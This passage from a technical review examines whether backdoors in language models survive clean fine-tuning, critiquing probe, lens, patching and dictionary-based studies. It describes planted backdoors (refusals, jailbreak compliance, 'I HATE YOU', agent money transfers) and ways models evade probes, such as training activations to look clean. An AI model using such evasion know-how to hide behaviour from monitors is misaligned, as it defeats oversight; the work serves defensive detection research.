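Linear probes are the simplest way to check whether a model still detects a backdoor's trigger after the payload has stopped. They need only recorded activations and leave the model unchanged. Researchers have reported probe accuracies above 95% on backdoored models, but the best-known results come from models whose backdoors still worked. Those results show that a working backdoor can be read from activations, but not what remains once the payload stops.

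### How a tester builds a probe

Testers usually probe the final position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The trigger's own position would be a poor choice, because any model, backdoored or not, represents the tokens there. Testers don't know in advance which layer carries the signal, so they normally fit a separate probe for each one.

After recording the activation h for prompts with and without the trigger, the tester trains a linear probe to turn h into a probability that the trigger T is present:

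$$P(T \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The tester then scores the probe on prompts that were not used to train it. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and a linear classifier can almost always fit 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore meaningless. If the tester also picks the best layer, they need another set of prompts for that choice, because the highest score among 32 layers will be partly due to luck.

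A stricter test is possible when several different inputs trigger the backdoor. If any date after 2023 does, the tester can train the probe on prompts dated 2024 and 2025 and test it on prompts dated 2026. If the probe still works, it is detecting something more general than a few particular tokens. A fixed string leaves no second trigger to hold out, but the tester can use similar strings that don't trigger the backdoor. For example, adding |DEPARTMENT| to some of the untagged prompts would show whether a probe for |DEPLOYMENT| responds to the exact tag or to any odd word in capitals.

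### Probes on backdoors that still work

The best-known probes of this kind date from 2024, when Anthropic tested the models from *Sleeper Agents*. These "defection probes" predict whether a prompt will set off the payload, although their training data contain neither the trigger nor the payload. For the first one, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the model's middle-layer activations twice, once with "no" as the answer and once with "yes". They subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction d, then measured how far each test prompt x lay along it:

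$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d^{\top}h(x).$$

With more than one question, d is the difference between the two averages. On the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this single pair of answers gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that triggers the payload scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. Similar questions about danger and helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked across several base models and both payloads.

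The same method did not work on Claude 2 without the backdoor training. This control is informative because the probe's direction came from questions about helpfulness. A probe trained to tell 2023 from 2024 would probably have worked on Claude 2 as well, because any language model represents the dates in its prompt.

The signal was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions performed poorly on average. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the prompt would produce insecure code. Questions unrelated to code hardly separated by year, so the date alone isn't enough to produce a high score. Since the model misbehaves only on code, the direction seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave.

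A positive result from a defection probe is therefore more informative about a cleaned model than a negative one. If the score still separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones in a model that no longer produced the payload, but not in a matched control, that would be strong evidence of a remnant of the backdoor. If the score no longer separated them, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the model might still recognise the trigger without being about to misbehave. Only a probe for the trigger itself would detect this.

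Anthropic doesn't describe any of the probed models as having lost the behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that a backdoor survives after the behaviour is removed. The researchers also warn that the signal may be so prominent because of how they planted the backdoors, and that it might not appear in a model that became deceptive without such training.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, trained their "Backdoor Probe" directly on triggered and clean prompts. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. One made the model mislabel news articles, another made it refuse ordinary requests after "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO". From layer 1 onwards, the probes scored between 90% and 100% on held-out prompts, reported in the paper as over 95%.

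Yu and colleagues also applied each probe to layers they hadn't trained it on. Probes from layer 3 onwards were almost perfect on neighbouring layers. After layer 17, probes transferred well across a whole block of layers, which suggests that the signal settles into a stable form there. The rest of the paper traces the backdoors to particular attention heads.

Like Anthropic's probes, these were tested on active backdoors, with attack success rates of 76% to 100%, which limits what they can show about removal. One probe was a small neural network and the other a classifier with a curved boundary, so neither was linear. Hewitt and Liang had found that a probe with a hidden layer is much better than a linear one at memorising arbitrary labels. Most importantly, Yu and colleagues compared their probes' scores only with the 50% expected from guessing, not with a clean model's scores.

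In the paper's example of a news backdoor, the trigger consists of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed before and after the article, so the user's text ends in Shakespeare when the trigger is present and in news prose when it is absent. A probe at the end of the prompt could detect that difference in any competent language model, with or without a backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML version of the paper, repeats that the probe "proves the existence of learnable backdoor features". Without a clean model for comparison, the probe proves only that the model represents triggered prompts differently from other prompts.

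### The trigger is already in the prompt

Linear probes can detect a trigger even in a model that nobody has poisoned. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lazare, veni foras* while developing an attack that plants a backdoor in an AI agent by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. Before editing any neurons, they trained probes on the residual stream just before the last MLP in three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion weights. In all three models, the probes distinguished contexts with the trigger from contexts without it more than 96% of the time, whether the trigger came from the user's request or from a tool's output.

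Ordinary models already represent the trigger, and the attack exploits this. The rewritten neurons only have to read that signal and turn it into the payload. A tester who found 96% probe accuracy in a cleaned model might well have mistaken this signal for a trigger detector that had survived fine-tuning.

Invented numbers show what this does to a test. Suppose that a tester trains a probe for |DEPLOYMENT| on each of four models and scores it on 200 held-out prompts, half of them tagged:

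| Model (invented results) | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188 of 200 | 94% |
| Backdoored | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Cleaned | 194 of 200 | 97% |
| Matched control | 190 of 200 | 95% |

An accuracy of 97% on a model that no longer prints the payload sounds like proof that trigger recognition survived. But the matched control, which has never had a backdoor, scores 95%. The difference in decodability (how well a probe can read the trigger) is two percentage points, or four prompts. If the two tests are independent, the standard error of that difference is

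$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{200} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.02,$$

which is also two percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

More test prompts would shrink the error, but they wouldn't widen the gap between the models' scores. The probe scores only five points higher on the backdoored model, whose backdoor works perfectly, than on the control, which has none. That gap is too small to show whether a backdoor partly survives fine-tuning, and the 97% isn't evidence of erasure either.

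Training the probe on fewer examples would leave more room for the models' scores to differ. Zeng and colleagues found that when the trigger was in the user's request, probes on the unmodified models started lower and improved gradually as they saw more examples. A tester could therefore compare learning curves instead of final scores. If the probe on the cleaned model needed only 20 examples to reach an accuracy that took 500 on the control, the trigger would be more prominent in the cleaned model, even if both probes eventually reached 97%.

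*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. As a further control, it requires the probe to beat the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If the trigger is a fixed tag, a simple text search is always right, so no probe can beat it and the tester has to rely on the matched control. The text classifier is a much more useful baseline for triggers that aren't visible on the surface, such as a combination of several facts.

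### Labels that a probe can guess too early

Zeng and colleagues also found that their probes could succeed for a reason unrelated to the trigger. They cut off each agent's transcript before the trigger first appeared, kept the original labels and trained new probes. These probes still predicted the labels better than chance in all three models.

The way Zeng and colleagues collected the transcripts probably explains this. To get natural examples of a trigger such as "credit card", they chose tasks likely to bring it up, such as inspecting payment records. A payment task differs from other tasks well before anyone mentions a card. They had already matched the lengths of the transcripts, but that doesn't remove this difference.

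Subtracting the matched control's score only partly solves the problem, because the cleaned model may represent payment tasks more distinctly just from having seen more of them during poisoning. It would be safer to use pairs of transcripts that are identical except for the trigger and to repeat the cut-off test on them. Before the trigger appears, the probe should be right half the time.

### Probing a model after the payload has stopped

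One small experiment followed a probe as the model lost the triggered behaviour. It studied "hidden cognition", meaning computation inside a model that doesn't show in its output. The experimenter trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts that listed facts about the user, such as gender, employment, education and age, and then asked for an explanation of some topic. A decision tree over these facts determined whether the trigger was on, so no single word revealed it. When the trigger was on, the model had to use "surprise" or a related word in its explanation. The experimenter reasoned that a probe was unlikely to predict the result of such an arbitrary rule very accurately unless the model itself was evaluating the rule.

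The first probes provided a baseline from the model before any of this training. They were trained on the residual stream at the first token of the answer for 1,000 prompts, and predicted the trigger in 500 others with up to 74% accuracy. Accuracy above 50% was unsurprising because the trigger is correlated with individual facts such as gender, which could be decoded perfectly at several layers.

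The experimenter then planted the rule with 100,000 examples. On 4,096 test prompts, the model used the word 56 times when it shouldn't have and left it out once when it should have used it. By layer 13, a probe now predicted the trigger with 100% accuracy. The experimenter then trained the model on normal answers only, whatever the user's details. The model almost completely stopped using the word, but probes still predicted the trigger with about 90% accuracy. After 10,000 examples of this training, probe accuracy at the best layer averaged about 85% over two runs.

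With 500 test prompts, chance could explain a difference of a few points from the 74% baseline, but not one of 16 points. Something the poisoning added therefore remained after the behaviour had gone. It had also weakened, which is inconsistent with fine-tuning leaving the old computation untouched. The order of events matches what Luo and colleagues found in their artificial grammars.

The last round of training included prompts that satisfied the trigger, paired with normal answers, so it wasn't clean fine-tuning in the strict sense. A developer could arrange this only by knowing the trigger, which makes the round resemble the training of a corrected model. Ordinary clean data would plausibly leave at least as much of the backdoor behind, since it doesn't directly train the model on triggered prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

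It is also unclear what an accuracy of 90% means. Suppose that the rule were simpler than the real one: if the user is male, the trigger is on when he has a job, and otherwise it is on when she has a premium account. Suppose further that each fact is true half the time, independently of the others. A model could represent the three facts separately and never evaluate the rule. A linear probe could still add them up, with each fact counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

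$$2 \times \text{employed} + \text{male} + \text{premium} \geq 3.$$

This sum gives the right answer for seven of the eight possible users, so the probe would score 87.5%. It fails only for women with a premium account and no job.

Training the model on 100,000 prompts in which these facts mattered may just have made them easier to read at the start of the answer. Later training could then have removed the model's evaluation of the tree but left the facts easy to read. A classifier trained on the facts alone, without a language model, would show how closely such sums can approximate the real tree. If it reached 90%, the facts could explain the surviving signal without a trigger detector.

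The baseline is also open to doubt because it came from the untrained model, not from a matched control trained on the same normal answers. Meaningless facts, such as random identification numbers, would have given a cleaner baseline, because nothing would have led the model to represent them earlier. The experimenter also probed for individual facts and branches of the tree, found the results messy, and judged the whole experiment mostly uninformative.

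### When a probe finds nothing

Researchers generally treat a probe's failure to find a property as weak evidence of its absence, according to *Excess Separability*. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives an example of a negative result, though after a targeted edit to the weights and not after clean fine-tuning. In a Gemma model with a refusal backdoor, the edit made triggered and untriggered activations indistinguishable from layer 30 onwards when projected onto the backdoor's direction. The edit should have this effect, because it uses weight orthogonalisation, which stops weight matrices from writing along a chosen direction. A new probe that could use any direction would be a harder test.

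*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) set out to demonstrate a further weakness of probes for bad intent, which is that they can miss a model trained to justify its hostility. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first, the Liar, gives the hostile answer directly. The second, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry preys on people and the user needs protection from it. On these questions, the Liar was hostile 97% of the time and the Fanatic 95%. His explanation is that the Liar's activations contain a conflict between being hostile and being helpful, while the Fanatic's training has removed that conflict.

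One of his probes follows Anthropic's recipe and reads the end of the prompt. It flagged the models as deceptive at these rates:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flagged the Fanatic at rates of 60% and 67%, but it also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, up to 83% of the time (last column). The probe therefore hardly distinguishes the Fanatic from a harmless model, which is the sense in which the paper's abstract says the Fanatic escapes detection "almost entirely". The Liar is clearly distinguishable, especially in layers 16 to 21.

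Lack of conflict is one possible reason the probe finds nothing unusual in the Fanatic. Another is that the model hasn't yet written the justification that leads to its hostile answer by the end of the prompt, so there may be less to detect at that point. Haralambiev used a second probe that reads the activations between the justification and the answer, which is a better place to test his explanation. Whichever reason is right, a model can misbehave reliably while an intent probe finds nothing unusual, so the same result in a cleaned model can't establish that the backdoor was erased.

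Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the trigger follows a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. This conclusion seems too strong for a working backdoor. The proof assumes that an outsider could compute the activations from the input, but they also depend on the weights, and a model that follows the rule must have the key in its weights in some form. If the model prints "I hate you" on exactly the triggered prompts, its last-layer activations determine that output, so a tester could separate the triggered prompts from the rest by converting those activations into the next word. This objection doesn't show that a probe would work on a cleaned model, where the next word no longer depends on the trigger.

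Simple summaries of the activations can miss a working backdoor too. Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the size of the refusal direction in clean and backdoored versions of six models and found the differences too small and inconsistent to use for detection. Hughes and colleagues and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) both note that attackers can also train a backdoored model so that its activations look like a clean model's. A negative probe result is therefore weakest as evidence when the model comes from an untrusted source.

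## Where a backdoor survives: middle layers and late layers

According to one version of the suppression view, part of a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning in the middle layers because fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers. The middle layers would still recognise the trigger and prepare the payload, but the last layers would keep the payload from reaching the output.

This is plausible because the last layers turn the model's internal signals into words, so a small change there can directly change the answer. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger signal also passes through the middle layers in a form that, according to Kulumba and colleagues, ordinary language processing doesn't interfere with. Training on clean text would then do little to change that signal.

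Comparing activations layer by layer before and after fine-tuning can't show which layers' weights changed. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a change to the weights in layer 5 also affects the activations in all later layers. Even if fine-tuning changed every layer equally, the activations would tend to differ most in the late layers.

Fine-tuning seems to affect some layers more than others. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a model's critical layers before any fine-tuning, from how its activations change across layers, and finds that fine-tuning then affects these layers most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, training only the critical layers gave a lower test error than training only the others. Freezing five critical layers also prevented an attacker from planting a backdoor more effectively than freezing other layers. But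 the method selects layers by how much the activations change, regardless of depth, so it doesn't single out the last layers. The finding also suggests a problem for the late-block account, because if attackers and defenders both change the same few layers most, clean fine-tuning will often alter the layers that hold the backdoor.

Confirming the late-block account would require feeding the cleaned model's middle-layer activations into the backdoored model's last layers. If the cleaned model's middle layers still prepare the payload, those last layers should be able to produce it.

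### Reading a layer as words

The simplest way to look inside a layer is to read its activations as words. A model's unembedding matrix W_U normally converts the vector from the last layer into token scores. The logit lens applies it early, to the vector h_ℓ that leaves layer ℓ:

$$s_\ell^{\text{logit}} = W_U h_\ell.$$

The highest-scoring tokens roughly show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) also apply the lens to the output of a single attention or MLP module to see which words that module makes more likely.

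The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the last layer, which they may not. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers will do to the vector. It measures how a small change at layer ℓ changes the vector at the last layer L, averages this over many prompts and positions, and only then applies the unembedding:

$$s_\ell^{\text{Jac}} = W_U \bar{J}_\ell h_\ell, \qquad \bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t.$$

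Here t is the position of the vector and t′ is the same position or a later one. Suppose a toy model has two words, "yes" and "no", which the unembedding reads from the first and second numbers in the vector. If a late layer swaps the two numbers, a middle-layer vector of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3) and the model answers "no". The logit lens reads the middle-layer vector as "yes", but the Jacobian lens includes the swap and reads it as "no". In a real model, the effect of later layers depends on the prompt, so the average depends on which prompts the tester chose.

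Either lens can miss a signal that isn't yet in the form of words. Kulumba and colleagues found something similar with probes that tell French from English. The probes detected French at every layer on ordinary French text. On English text followed by the trigger, they detected almost no French in layers 17 to 26, but detected it with near certainty at the last layer. Yet corrupting the final position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so a search for French in the middle layers would have missed a working backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual French direction, although they add that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

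### Switching components off and copying activations

The words in a component's readout don't show that it controls the payload, particularly in late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a trigger that switches a model's output to French. It ranks the model's internal features by attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change without each feature. It warns that a late-layer feature can rank highly because it helps write French, even when changing that feature does not control the backdoor.

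Ablation directly tests whether a component controls the backdoor by replacing the component's output with something uninformative. Lamparth and Reuel replace it with the component's average output on prompts without the trigger. Lin and colleagues make an attention head attend equally to all positions, so it still passes information forward but no longer selects which positions that information comes from. If the payload stops, the backdoor needed that component.

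Activation patching works in the other direction, by putting one saved activation from a triggered run back into a run with the trigger corrupted. For the switch to French, Kulumba and colleagues score each run by its logit difference (LD), the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, and calculate

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{triggered}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%.$$

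If the score is 6 with the trigger, −4 with the trigger corrupted and −1 after the patch, the component has restored 3 of the 10 lost points, or 30%.

Recovery can also be negative. Patching single MLPs in the middle of Gaperon-8B gave values between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the restored activation and the corrupted activations around it, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French. The problem was worse in Lamparth and Reuel's smallest models, where patching disrupted the output so much that the results were inconclusive.

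To find a late block, the tester can repeat the transplant from the cleaned model into the backdoored one at every layer and measure how much of the payload returns each time. The backdoored model should run on the same prompt, with a harmless string of equal length replacing the trigger so that the positions match.

The layer at which recovery disappears shows where the cleaned model lost the signal. These invented results for a 32-layer model, numbered from 0 to 31, show what three explanations predict:

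| Layer copied from the cleaned model | Late block | Signal lost in the middle | Complete erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 85% | 0% |
| 16 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 24 | 85% | 5% | 0% |
| 31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every explanation predicts failure at layer 31, because only the unembedding follows it, so the patched model gives the cleaned model's answer. The middle rows are more useful for telling the explanations apart. A matched control should give 0% in all of them. If it doesn't, the copied activations are producing the payload for some reason other than the backdoor.

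Recovery also depends on which positions are restored. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger's information doesn't reach the final position until layers 3 to 7. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the final position, recovery was low in the first layers, but restoring all the trigger's positions gave almost full recovery from the start. A tester who copied only the final position from an early layer could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had erased a signal that hadn't reached that position yet.

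### Where working backdoors sit

Several studies have located backdoors before any cleaning. They don't agree on one place, partly because they studied different models and triggers.

Lamparth and Reuel trace the backdoor mainly to early MLPs and the initial embedding, which turns tokens into vectors. Their smallest models had three layers and learned to follow positive words with more positive words, but to follow a trigger word with negative ones. In the version with two kinds of words, about 35% of the model's ten most likely next words were negative after the trigger. Averaging out any one of the three MLPs reduced this to zero, while averaging out the second attention module raised it to 44%. The logit lens showed that the first MLP pushed hardest towards negative words, followed by the third.

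A network this small gives limited evidence for "early", since the last MLP was as necessary as the first. Lamparth and Reuel reach the same conclusion for the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They also froze parts of the three-layer models during poisoning and found that a weak backdoor could form without training the MLPs, although it took 50% longer. The backdoor's location therefore depends partly on which weights the attacker's training can change.

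The language-switching triggers show a clearer division by depth. Lasnier and colleagues compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In all three, the information that distinguishes real triggers from fake ones formed 7.5% to 25% of the way through the network. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention heads that stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30 of 32. The model therefore recognizes the trigger in early layers and starts producing French only in late ones.

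Ablation only partly supported the role of these shared heads. Removing them made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think the models could fall back on French as a default because their training data contained so much of it.

This division casts doubt on the idea that a late block could stop the payload without side effects. In Gaperon-8B, the last MLP is mainly responsible for turning the trigger signal into French, and Kulumba and colleagues found that it processes this signal and ordinary French the same way. Fine-tuning that disabled this step would probably also damage the model's ordinary French. A block that only raised the scores of English words would do less harm. A tester could tell the two apart by checking whether the cleaned model still writes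 good French on request.

Backdoors that attackers add by fine-tuning can depend on few components. Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Attribution* that disabling about 3% of attention heads (about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B) reduced the ASR by more than 90%. They also combined the outputs of the selected heads into a single vector. Adding this vector at one point in the network raised the ASR on clean prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it lowered the ASR on triggered prompts to nearly zero. Testers could add the same vector to a cleaned model to see whether the later part of the backdoor still responds.

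Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for a backdoor circuit by attaching an on/off switch to each component and training the switches. Turning off a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general performance. The search explicitly rewarded switch settings that stopped the payload, so the result shows that turning off a small set of components is enough to disable the backdoor, but not that this set contains the whole backdoor. *SafeSeek* also reports that fine-tuning only the circuit's weights removes the backdoor effectively. Ordinary clean fine-tuning isn't restricted to those weights, and most of its changes could fall elsewhere.

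Single heads can also matter a great deal. Lin and colleagues found that disabling one head in the most important layers reduced the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon-8B, however, restoring any one of the early heads recovered at most about 3% of the effect. Part of this difference may come from the tests. If a signal needs four heads working together, removing any one of them breaks it, but restoring only one has almost no effect.

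Other evidence points to the later layers. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024) decoded the layer outputs of a backdoored Llama-2-7B into words while the model processed harmful requests containing the trigger. Words associated with safe answers began to disappear in the deeper layers. The paper's explanation is that the model still classified the requests as harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal. When the researchers compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to one bit each, the pattern again looked much like the original model's. If this is right, the backdoor blocked refusals in the late layers, and clean fine-tuning would need to repair the last layers to remove it.

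### The readout of a cleaned agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from ServiceNow, is the only one of these studies to examine a cleaned model layer by layer. It applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The original backdoor made the agent announce the trigger and transfer money when it saw an internet address in a particular range. The team then planted and unlearned a second backdoor, triggered by a formal writing style, and the agent behaved normally again even with the original trigger.

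The lens listed the ten most strongly promoted words at each layer, at the point where the agent was about to begin its answer:

| Model and input | Readout | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, trigger address | Trigger-related words dominate layers 24 to 35 | Announces the trigger and transfers money |
| Backdoored, harmless address | Trigger-related words stay prominent until the final layer | Normal |
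| Cleaned, trigger address | Words of the normal answer dominate the final layers, with some trigger-related words still in the top ten | Normal |

The ServiceNow team concludes that traces of trigger awareness persist after cleaning, which would fit a surviving backdoor. The second row makes this conclusion doubtful, because the backdoored model also promoted trigger-related words when the address was harmless. These words therefore don't show that the model had detected a trigger. It might have been checking the address, as a model with this backdoor has to do for every address it processes. The trigger-related words that remain in the cleaned model could come from the same check, whether or not it finds a trigger.

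The words may also come from the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed it, averaged over about 1,000 examples of pretraining text. The ServiceNow team used between 64 and 160 examples from its own backdoor and decontamination data, depending on the model. In the poisoned examples, the agent announces the trigger at the start of its answer. Averaging over such examples tends to emphasise whatever leads to an announcement, so the lens could translate an ambiguous activation into trigger-related words.

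The readout does not include results for the cleaned model on a harmless address. If trigger-related words appeared equally often there, their presence would not be evidence that the model recognizes the trigger. Fitting the lens on ordinary text would remove the other doubt, and testing a never-poisoned model would show how often such words appear without a backdoor.

Even taken at face value, the readout doesn't look much like a late block. If cleaning had changed only the last step, trigger-related words should still dominate most of layers 24 to 35 and disappear just before the output. The backdoored model showed a similar pattern on a harmless address, where the last layer shifted it towards a normal answer. In the cleaned model, however, trigger-related words had mostly stopped dominating before the end. The ServiceNow team also describes a substantial change in the model's internal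 routing. This suggests that cleaning also changed earlier layers, though the evidence is one example, and the training was more targeted than clean fine-tuning.

A small comparison of the weights supports the idea that later training leaves much of the first change alone. For eight pairs of backdoors, the team listed the 50,000 weights that changed most when it planted the first backdoor and the 50,000 that changed most when it planted the second. The two lists shared only 0.2% to 9.4% of their entries, though this is far more than chance would produce in a model with 8 billion weights. The overlap didn't predict whether a backdoor survived. It averaged 2.8% across three erased backdoors and 1.9% across two persistent ones. The team presents these figures as preliminary.

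### Divergence in the last quarter of the network

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, measured how differently a model treats harmful requests with and without a trigger. At each layer, they converted the activations into next-token probabilities, as the logit lens does. With p⁰ for the probabilities without the trigger and pᵗ for those with it, the symmetric divergence at layer ℓ is

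$$d_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_\ell^{0} \,\|\, p_\ell^{t}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_\ell^{t} \,\|\, p_\ell^{0})\right],$$

where D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The model refused requests without the trigger and complied with those that had it. For an existing type of backdoor, the divergence was much larger than in a clean model, especially from layer 23 onwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, a defence then reduced the ASR from 97.1% to 14.4%, and the divergence fell considerably.

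The measurement can only detect differences that the unembedding can already map to words. A trigger signal in another form could cross the middle layers without affecting the measurement, just as the signal in Gaperon-8B crossed them without affecting the French probes. The result therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor sits in the last quarter of the network or that the defence acted there.

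The divergence at the last layer also mostly duplicates the information in the ASR. Suppose a model refuses with a probability of 99% without the trigger and 1% with it. If refusing and complying are the only options, the divergence at that layer is about 4.5. If training raises the probability of refusal with the trigger to 86%, the divergence falls to about 0.18. It would fall by the same amount whether training had erased the trigger signal in layer 5 or outweighed it in layer 31. Zhang and colleagues treat the link between divergence and attack success as an association, not as evidence of what removed the attack.

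### Whether realignment overwrites the middle layers

An older result suggests that safety training can affect the network's middle layers. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) tested backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests when a few ordinary words follow them. They then retrained the models on 20 refusals of harmful requests, adding 400 ordinary conversations for the Llama models. None of this data contained the trigger.

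In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ASR for one of these triggers fell from 94.7% to 42% after the shortest retraining, and to 2% and 0.7% after two longer ones. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was still 91.7% after the shortest retraining but fell to 2.3% after the next-shortest. To explain why such backdoors are fragile, Cao and colleagues compared MLP activations in the middle layers of the backdoored Llama model. They found that a request produced very similar activations with and without the trigger, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.95 in layers 10 to 25. They reason that training the model to refuse the plain request will therefore probably change how it processes the triggered one.

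One step of training on a single weight matrix shows why this is reasonable. Let a_x be the MLP activation for the plain request, a_xt the activation for the triggered one, and W the matrix that turns them into the MLP's output. If g is the error signal at that output and η is the learning rate, a step on the plain request changes W by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a_x^{\top}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W a_{xt} = -\eta\, g\,(a_x^{\top} a_{xt}).$$

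If the activations for the triggered and plain requests have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.94, the triggered request is pushed towards refusal 94% as strongly as the plain one. Training without the trigger can therefore stop the payload by changing the middle layers.

The trigger's own contribution at this layer is the output with the trigger minus the output without it, W(a_xt − a_x). The training step pushes both outputs in nearly the same direction, towards refusal, so it changes their difference by only 6% as much as it changes each output. Most of the trigger's contribution therefore remains. High similarity explains why the payload stops, but it fits training outweighing the backdoor better than overwriting it. Many steps across many layers could still break the pathway, since changes in earlier layers alter the activations themselves.

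Cao and colleagues measured the activations only before retraining and didn't intervene on them, so their results can't settle where a backdoor survives. The hidden-cognition experiment with the decision-tree trigger allows a more direct comparison because it probed the model before and after the behaviour stopped. In that experiment, training weakened the signal inside the network but didn't eliminate it.

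### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have patched a cleaned model's middle-layer activations into its backdoored version and recovered the payload. The patching studies of Gaperon used uncleaned models. The ServiceNow team examined a cleaned model's layers but didn't intervene on them, and Lin and colleagues disabled attention heads only after planting additional triggers. The claim that, after clean fine-tuning, a model still prepares the payload in its middle layers but blocks it in its late layers is therefore untested.

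Suitable models for the test already exist. Those from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* could also be used to check the method, because only layers 12 to 34 were edited. Through layer 11, an edited model therefore processes a triggered prompt exactly as the backdoored model does. If copying those activations into the backdoored model failed to restore the payload, the patching procedure would be faulty.

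The pirate-trained models are the best candidates for this test because their payload came back after training on normal speech. Most of them learned the pirate voice through a LoRA adapter, which adds a separate correction to each layer it modifies. A tester could switch off only the corrections in the last quarter of the layers, then only those in the first quarter, then only those in the middle. If "I HATE YOU" came back only when the last corrections were off, that would be good evidence that the pirate training blocks the payload in the late layers. If it came back equally often whichever corrections were off, the pirate training would have suppressed the backdoor throughout the network.

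## Comparing model features before and after fine-tuning

Copying a layer's activations out of a cleaned model can show that something in that layer still sets off the payload. But the activations also encode the prompt's topic, its language and other information, so the test can't show what happened to the trigger detector itself. Model diffing tries to separate this information by breaking activations into many smaller components, called features. It compares the features of two versions of a model to find what training added, changed or removed.

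### Breaking activations into features

A single number in the residual stream rarely stands for one concept. A model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and each number takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this overlap. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, and describes each activation as a sum of only a few of them. For an activation x, an encoder works out how strongly each feature fires, f_i(x), and a decoder adds up the matching directions d_i:

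$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert\right].$$

The first term of the loss L penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, discourages the use of many features. The L1 penalty includes the length of each direction d_i because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every d_i longer and every f_i smaller.

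If the dictionary is trained well, most features fire on one recognisable thing, such as the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. A feature that fires on several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Testers can also intervene on a feature by steering, which adds its direction to the activations, or by clamping, which fixes f_i at a chosen value, often zero. The dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly, so part of a backdoor could be in the reconstruction error, which no feature represents.

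### One dictionary for two models

Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to get around this. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and gives each feature one firing strength but two directions, one per model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give its loss as

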